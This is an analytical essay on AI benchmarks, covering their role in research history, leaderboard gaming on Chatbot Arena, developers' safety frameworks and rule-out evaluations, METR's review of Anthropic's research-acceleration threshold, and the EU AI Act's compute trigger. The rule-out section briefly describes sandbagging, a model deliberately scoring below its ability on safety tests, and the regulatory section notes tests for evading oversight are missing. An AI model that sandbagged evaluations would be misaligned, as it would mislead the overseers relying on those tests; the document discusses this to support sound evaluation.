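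One benchmark can have all of these effects. Suppose a test ranks one kind of AI model slightly ahead of the others and researchers switch to that kind because of the result, which is an example of reactivity. If their work then makes it much better than the neglected kinds, the ranking has been partly self-fulfilling. If some of them also tune their models to quirks of the test that no user cares about, Goodhart's law applies as well.

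### How scores settled arguments about method

For about thirty years, AI researchers mostly chose their own problems and judged one another's theories. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews, archives and publication counts to trace what changed when benchmarks became dominant. It describes the early field as having plenty of ideas but being split into camps that could not settle their differences.

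DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, had two entries. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had written rules for recognising speech, while the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, which learns statistical patterns from recordings. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical entry won narrowly that year and clearly the next, against a larger field. These results settled a long debate about which approach worked better, even though the score was crude, counting the words each system got right and ignoring how much each word mattered to the sentence.

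A benchmark result also changed researchers' minds about neural networks in 2012. They had been out of fashion, partly because they were hard to train, when one called AlexNet beat every rival on ImageNet by more than 10 percentage points. AlexNet differed from a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989 mainly in size. Graphics chips let its builders use 60 million parameters, up from about 10,000. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around the approach. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a test that everyone understood.

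Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers used each method between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks grew rapidly after 2013, while work on the other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the field became much smaller. They call the result a monoculture, a farming term for growing a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves little variety. They argue that benchmarks encouraged it by rewarding caution. If a paper has to beat the best score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the model that holds the record. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict a breakthrough.

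Papers also show less often how much data a method needs. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, but tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these curves. A method that needs a tenth of the data but scores two points lower would look impressive on a learning curve and mediocre in such a table, so it would be harder to publish. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main conferences.

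Theory also lost influence. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to alchemy. LeCun replied that preferring a worse method because it has a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a feedback loop in which reviewers rely more heavily on a large neural network's score because nobody can easily see how the network works, which makes it hard to judge in any other way.

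Funding pushed in the same direction. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Those companies had the data and computers that large networks need, and good commercial reasons to prefer steady gains to risky ideas.

This history shows that research narrowed, but not how much benchmarks contributed. Cheap graphics chips and huge datasets arrived at about the same time, as Koch and Peterson acknowledge, and many researchers surely switched to neural networks because they worked better. Complaints about the publishing incentives have continued. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that reviewers should judge a paper by its central idea and by experiments designed to test it. It also notes that random variation between training runs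 can be larger than the gain a paper reports.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers relied on the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to datasets, and analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

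G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one. For example, it is 0.60 for five datasets with 28, 11, 6, 3 and 2 uses.

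That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Across the website, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks. In the typical community, 62.5% of the datasets were made for its own task, but 57.8% of dataset uses involved datasets made for another task. Only about 7% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for it. Koch gives a social reason for this in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but still need a famous one for the paper to be taken seriously.

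There are also good reasons for concentration. Two methods are easier to compare if both teams use the same data, and few institutions can afford to collect data from self-driving cars. Koch stresses that the study measured the risk of distorted progress and did not show that distortion had occurred. The trend was weaker for language tasks, where its direction depended somewhat on the statistical model. The data end before modern chatbots, so they are weak evidence about today's language models. However, SWE-Bench's large lead over SWE-Lancer in the 2026 count of benchmark uses suggests that researchers still favour a few tests.

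### Normalizing research

Campolo argues that researchers accepted so much measurement because benchmarks reduce conflict among them. The historian Thomas Kuhn used "normal science" for periods when scientists share a framework and solve puzzles within it. AI had rarely had such periods, so Campolo writes instead of "normalizing research", an active process in which people set their theoretical quarrels aside and compete on a score.

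Researchers usually adopt benchmarks under pressure from outsiders. Campolo draws on Theodore Porter's history of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which adopted cost-benefit analysis when politicians began to challenge its judgement. Speech researchers were in a similarly weak position when they accepted DARPA's tests, and one compared taking them to being back in first grade. They later came to enjoy the tests, and the linguist Mark Liberman, who knew many of them, likened the cycle of adjusting a system and checking its score to gambling and called it "addictive".

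Campolo also thinks that benchmarks keep researchers focused on the present. The "state of the art" is whichever model leads today, and when a benchmark saturates, someone builds a harder one and the competition resumes. Campolo offers these ideas as hypotheses, and this one fits the history less well than the idea that benchmarks settle disputes, since a developer that trains a model for two years is planning beyond today's leaderboard. But benchmarks settled only some disputes. ImageNet ended the argument about which method classified photographs best, but Rahimi and LeCun could still disagree about whether anyone needed to understand why.

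### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

When companies compete for a place on a leaderboard, they can also work on the leaderboard itself. Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, lets anyone type a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

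where s_A and s_B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer A about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model privately and could then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the contest data, which companies can use for training. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

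Picking the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest of 27 equal versions will be about 10 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the exaggeration at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had estimated 100 points or more, but LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck alone is more convincing.

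However, companies test versions that differ, so choosing the winner finds the version that voters like most, and that advantage does not fade with more votes. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, the operators wrote that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". This is right if a vote after a short exchange reflects what people need from a chatbot; otherwise, private testing helps companies optimise for the wrong thing. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first reply missed the point, since a company that can discard dozens of low scores has a strong incentive to game the system.

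Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb on the live site. Even so, the result shows that a company with more Arena data can prepare better for Arena-style questions.

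Other parts of the dispute are mostly about definitions. LMArena says that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena and that Singh and colleagues put the share at 8.8%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues separately counted models whose developers publish only the weights, and including those brings their total to 38.6%.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. Such impressions are weak evidence of a model's quality, but *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely explanation for the mismatch. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released to the public, so the score didn't apply to the model people could use.

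LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also promised to mark retired models, because Singh and colleagues had found 205 that it had dropped without telling their developers. The researchers had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three private versions per company.

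### The comparison with IQ tests

Chatbot Arena lets its users choose the questions, but most benchmark makers choose the tasks themselves. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares benchmarks with IQ tests and argues that makers cannot choose tasks without relying on values. "Intelligent" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and praises, like "open-minded", so deciding which abilities count as intelligence requires deciding which abilities are worth having.

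Psychologists tried to avoid this by measuring g, the general factor in people's test scores. But g may depend on which tests they include. Benchmark makers face the same difficulty when they average scores. Suppose model A scores 90% on grammar and 60% on detecting abusive language, while model B scores 70% and 76%. A wins on a simple average, by 75% to 73%. If detecting abuse counts double, B wins by 74% to 70%. The right weighting depends on what the benchmark's makers want AI models to be good at, so they can't find it by measurement.

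Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer benchmarks whose makers explain their choices about what to test. They praise HELM, a collection of language tests that includes abuse detection, for reporting several measures for each use, so that readers can see when a gain in accuracy comes with a loss on another measure. Someone can accept all this and still treat each score as a fact, because the values that influenced the decision to test grammar don't change how many grammar questions a model got right.

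Values also enter through path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to pursue. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low IQ scores, those children may do worse on the next test, which makes the first test look more predictive than it was. Similarly, when neural networks lead the benchmarks, they attract more researchers, better software and more suitable chips, and their lead grows. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which reason explicitly with probabilities, would do after the same investment.

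The effect of benchmarks on the research they measure, called the performative effect, is hard to test because nobody can rerun the history of AI with the money spent differently. Neural networks were neglected until their results on a benchmark revived interest in them, which is evidence that benchmarks don't completely lock the field into its dominant approach. But neural networks also needed graphics chips, which companies had already developed for video games. A rival approach that needs a different kind of chip might not have one available.

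### Famous problems as a benchmark for mathematics

Mathematics is the newest field in which AI companies have turned other people's goals into a test. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argue that this harms the field because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

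Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding, because mathematicians normally had to develop new ideas to do it, and others could learn those ideas and apply them elsewhere. If a company's AI model produces a correct proof that few people study, the problem is solved but mathematicians may understand little more than before. This resembles Goodhart's law, except that nobody has cheated. Unlike a software repair that passes a faulty test but may not work, a correct proof settles the question.

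The opposing view is that answers are valuable in themselves, and that people can work on understanding a proof after they have it. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is a precedent from biology. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which biophysical models had not done reliably across many kinds of protein. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the 2024 Nobel Prize for this work as the first for benchmark-driven research. A biologist who needs a protein's shape can use the prediction without a theory of how the protein folds.

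AlphaFold is a better precedent for some kinds of mathematics than for others. An engineer who needs to know whether a method always works may be content with a checked proof. Someone who studies prime numbers to understand them mainly wants an explanation, which the count of solved problems doesn't measure. The medallists have a strong case against using that count to measure mathematical progress, but a weaker case against solving the problems.

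### Hardt's defence

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks but agrees with critics that they encourage narrow research and gaming, contain biased data and give large companies an advantage. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to lock test data away, but researchers put it on the internet, where thousands of people tuned their models against it. According to the theory of the time, this should have failed, yet the field advanced.

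Hardt's explanation starts from a benchmark's single criterion, the ranking on the test data. Researchers therefore don't have to convince a reviewer that an idea is elegant or fits the accepted theory. This is how statistical speech recognition beat rules written by linguists, and how neural networks overcame their stigma. Peer review by the same experts might well have kept both approaches out for longer.

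He also argues that benchmarks only needed to rank models correctly. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny, blurred pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Models still rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order has held up elsewhere. Researchers could therefore test ideas on the small pictures with little compute and scale up the best ones.

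Even the critics' evidence supports much of this. Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, the field gave up its independence to outside funders and their tests. Computers were also far slower in the earlier period, so the comparison is imperfect. But anyone who thinks free exploration would have done better has to explain why it achieved so little in its first thirty years.

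Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* suggests that defenders often treat a benchmark as a compass, which only has to point towards better models, while critics attack it as a certificate that a model has reached a certain level. This difference explains a lot of the disagreement, but not all of it. The complaint about Chatbot Arena is that its rankings may not point towards better models. The worry about monoculture would remain even if every ranking were correct, because a ranking covers only the methods that somebody has developed far enough to enter.

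Hardt doubts that the old method will keep working on its own for language models. One problem is that each model has trained on different text, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. Outside testers could do this with models whose weights are public, but they would need the company's cooperation for the rest.

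Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They lose to both A and B on the first two tasks, but finish between B and A on the third. A's average worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks in this way, and that rankings are more sensitive to such additions when the tasks are more varied.

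## How developers use test results in safety decisions

If a new AI model consistently scores lower on biology tests than a model its developer has already judged safe to release, the new model probably adds little risk. A developer can't make this comparison for its most capable model, so it has to judge the danger directly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published rules for judging it, called safety frameworks.

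### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

To write a safety framework, a developer names a capability that would be too dangerous to release without safeguards and chooses tests to serve as proxies for it. The developer then decides what test result would count as reaching the capability and which safeguards would apply.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is reached when an AI model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such a model, Anthropic promises to filter dangerous requests, place controls on the trusted users it exempts from the filters, reward people who find ways around the filters, and secure the model against theft.

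Developers can't ask novices to build a real weapon, so they need substitutes. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common ones. A benchmark of biology questions is quick to run but gives limited insight into what a model could help someone do. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that stops most people from causing the harm, such as laboratory work, and testers check whether the model can guide a novice through it. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe imitation of a long stretch of the process, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates.

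Setting the threshold is harder. Anthropic defines its thresholds in words rather than scores, and admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has reached one.

### The rule-out argument

When a developer treats a low score as evidence that a dangerous capability is absent, it is using the test as a rule-out evaluation. The reasoning goes like this:

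1. The model can help someone cause the harm only if it can do a certain task.
2. The testers got the model to perform as well as it can.
3. The model failed the task.
4. So the model lacks the capability and cannot help anyone cause the harm.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true, but any of them can be false.

Experts may be wrong about which task is necessary. They might decide that poor laboratory skills hold novices back, and find that the model is bad at teaching those skills. But an attacker who recruits a trained technician doesn't need that help, and the model may still be useful for the rest of the plan. New abilities can also make an old test irrelevant. A model that can watch an experiment through a camera might be a better laboratory guide than its score on written questions suggests.

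The testers may also have failed to get the model's best performance, or mistaken a refusal for inability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for refusals and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Someone who later steals or misuses the model may also run it with better supporting software than the testers had.

A trial may fail to detect a model's effect because its sample is too small. Suppose 6 of 20 novices complete a simulated task with the model's help and 2 of 20 complete it without. The model appears to raise the completion rate by 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 24 points, so the result is consistent with no help at all and with a gain of more than 40 points. A developer could accurately report that the trial found no statistically significant effect, even though the trial has not ruled out a large one.

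### Claude Mythos Preview as a release decision

If a model passes a rule-out test, the developer can no longer rely on the test for reassurance and must decide what to do with a model that might be dangerous. The danger isn't certain, because causing the harm may also take things the model can't provide.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

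The uncertainty about finding flaws is a fairly weak objection to the restriction. Many organisations are slow to install patches, so an attacker with a model that exploits flaws well can start with flaws that are already public. The uncertainty matters more for Project Glasswing, because defenders mainly want to find flaws before attackers do.

If other developers kept to the trend, they would have models with similar abilities within months, so the restriction could only delay wider access to those abilities. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with added safeguards. The test results were enough to justify a delay, although they did not establish how much the model would help a real attacker.

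### A staff survey in place of saturated tests

Hacking tests could still show a difference between Mythos Preview and earlier models, but Anthropic had largely run out of useful tests for another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that if AI models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare safeguards.

By the time Anthropic wrote its February 2026 risk report, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Failing those tests would have been evidence that the model couldn't replace a researcher. Since it passed, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether modest improvements to the model's scaffold and tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

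METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk. In the employee survey, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45%, which is not a low risk, would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

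Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or changed their minds, so that none of the 16 believed the model met it. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. It noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias the results. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out. METR's own trial with programmers had also shown that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work.

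METR also disputed the premise that only a model able to fully automate research would pose the risk. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not do this. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own evaluations supported this conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating much of any dangerous field of research. This is better evidence than the survey, but developers don't have evidence from public use when they first decide whether to release a model.

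### Measuring the pace of progress

METR recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently it trains its models. Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic counts its AI-research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

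Doubling means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by g each year, the doubled rate is:

g × g = g²

In Anthropic's example, computing power increases threefold and algorithms improve threefold in a year, so g is 9. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean an 81-fold increase in a year. Saying that progress is twice as fast is a much stronger claim than saying that researchers are twice as productive, because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the speed of progress.

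Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how quickly its models are improving. The company fits one line to the models' scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. This ratio can depend heavily on the date chosen. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was about 1.9 if the second line began with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 4.3 if that line began with Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored close to the line for the earlier models.

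An index of general capability can also miss progress in the specific ability a threshold covers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to Model 2, an unreleased system in Anthropic's August report. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't give it many general skills.

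Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI R&D work Claude can lead. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight, for 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This measure is more relevant to the threshold than an exam score, but a company can automate a lot of work without doubling its rate of progress.

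### Just under two

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

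The figure of 1.97 is only 0.03 below two, and the uncertainty around it is far larger than that gap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

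### METR inside Anthropic

METR had unusual access for that review. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's research from the inside. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on training, staffing and the scores of unreleased models.

METR estimated from this work that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index alone, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models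 more closely to benchmarks.

Anthropic's threshold of two falls within all of these ranges. The data are good evidence that progress sped up, but they can't establish whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. An outsider with access only to released models would have measured less acceleration.

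METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls reported by The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them quickly and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress.

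METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that testers can check. Much of research is deciding which question to ask, and progress on that may have been slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up since then look larger than it is.

Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence in METR's report that readers can't check most of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

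Publishing the details could speed up other companies and so increase the risk METR was studying. That is a serious reason not to publish them, but a weaker reason to keep them from everyone outside Anthropic and METR. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, which would let someone else examine the evidence without making it public.

### A threshold met by forecast

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

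The two statements are consistent because Anthropic's policy covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. Zinner gives a good reason for including forecasts. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it has already happened, so a company that waits for the scores may act too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards.

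But outsiders have even less information for judging a forecast than for judging a benchmark score. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much it expects progress to speed up, or when.

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security projects, systematic checks of whether its models have dangerous goals, and records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. After declaring the threshold met, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

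### What developers gain by deciding in advance

People can defend safety frameworks while accepting that the tests are imperfect. A company that decides what to do only after training a powerful model will be under commercial pressure to find reasons to release it. If the company has already published a threshold, employees and outsiders can ask whether the model has reached it and what the company will do. Anthropic counts its policy's role as a "forcing function" among the policy's successes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the policy with modestly stronger safeguards and with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, though it did not produce agreement about how risky particular models are.

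The defence assumes that companies keep to what they published. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say the earlier policy matched capability levels with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. One executive argued that it made little sense to bind the company while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. Later in 2026, the company updated its thresholds for AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can correct a bad threshold, but they also let a company move one that its models are about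 to reach.

Even so, the published threshold made Anthropic easier to hold to account. Because the company had defined a doubling of progress, METR could compare 1.97 with the threshold of 2 and object to how the public report described the result. METR could not have made such a comparison if Anthropic had only promised to "take care when progress is fast."

A developer could commit more firmly by naming the test, the result and the response together. For example, it could promise that if novices succeed 20 percentage points more often with a model's help, it won't release the model until its filters withstand attack. Anthropic considers that much detail premature while the technology changes so quickly. That objection is fair for tests that saturate within months, but weaker for trials that measure what people can do with a model, because a new model doesn't make the comparison with unaided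 people obsolete.

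## How regulators use benchmarks to classify and test models

Anthropic could revise its own thresholds when its models came close to them. A legal threshold is harder to change, and it has to work for every company and for models that nobody has built yet.

Measurements can serve three purposes in law. A regulator may use one to decide which models a law covers. A developer may use one to show that it has met a duty, such as testing for dangerous abilities. And a regulator may need one to justify blocking a release. A measurement that is good enough to decide coverage can still be far too weak to justify blocking a release.

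Suppose companies develop 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a benchmark flags 8 of the dangerous ones and 19 of the harmless ones. If the law requires closer testing of all 27 flagged models, the developers of the 19 harmless ones do some unnecessary work, which many people would accept. If the law blocks all 27, it keeps 19 harmless models off the market and still lets 2 dangerous ones through.

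### The EU's category of systemic risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk) places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

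Article 51 names no benchmark and no passing score. Instead, it contains a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. A common rule of thumb for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts, without testing the model.

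A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider must show, from the model's capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk. The provider would probably rely on low test scores, which makes this a rule-out argument like those in the companies' voluntary safety frameworks. But a provider that wants to leave the category has little reason to get the best performance out of its model on those tests.

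The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. It then has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation and the number of users. It also lists the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The annex gives no weights for these criteria, so two officials could reasonably disagree about the same model.

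In practice, most models in the EU's category are there because of the amount of computation used to train them, but benchmarks can help a provider get a model removed or help the Commission add a smaller one.

Providers in the category must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, try to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they have done so by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reports that the code's first two drafts mentioned benchmarks as an example of best-in-class evaluation. For showing compliance, the score matters less than whether the provider ran a suitable test. A provider whose model does alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge can still meet its duty by reporting the result and adding safeguards.

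As adopted in 2024, the Act let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but Article 51 is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure or add benchmarks without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

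### A category defined by the best current models

The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with "the most advanced" models, so a model can stop meeting it without becoming less dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview was among the most capable hacking models in April 2026. Newer models have since done better, so it may no longer meet the definition, although it can break into the same computers as before. The fixed threshold for training computation reduces this problem, because the amount used to train a model never falls.

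The choice of test can also affect how a model is classified. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired coding benchmark, the best system scored 99.4% and the weakest of the cheaper models 87.2%. An official who used that test might conclude that cheap models nearly match the most advanced ones and belong in the same category, but a harder test could show a large gap between them.

The word "recorded" creates another difficulty, because testers can record only what they have tested. None of the 194,955 benchmark questions in the analysis covered self-replication or evading human oversight. If a model were unusually good at either, an official would have little to compare it with.

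Laws often rely on a stand-in for what lawmakers care about. Most American states set the drink-driving limit at 0.08% alcohol in the blood, although some people drive badly below it and others reasonably well above it. That limit will still mean the same amount of alcohol in ten years, but a benchmark score can rise because of a better scaffold or leaked answers. A fixed score threshold also goes out of date. If lawmakers had drawn the line at 60% on MMLU in 2021, the law would probably cover most language models on sale today, including many that nobody worries about. The EU's relative definition avoids this problem but is hard to apply.

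### Computation as a trigger

Computation has real advantages for deciding which models a law covers. A developer knows the approximate total in advance, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly. Nobody has to argue about prompts or tools. But algorithms improve, so the same capability takes less computation each year. If a capability takes C₀ operations now and algorithms become a times as efficient each year, then after t years it takes:

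C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ

If efficiency improved threefold each year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Soon afterwards, the number of operations needed would fall below the EU's threshold too.

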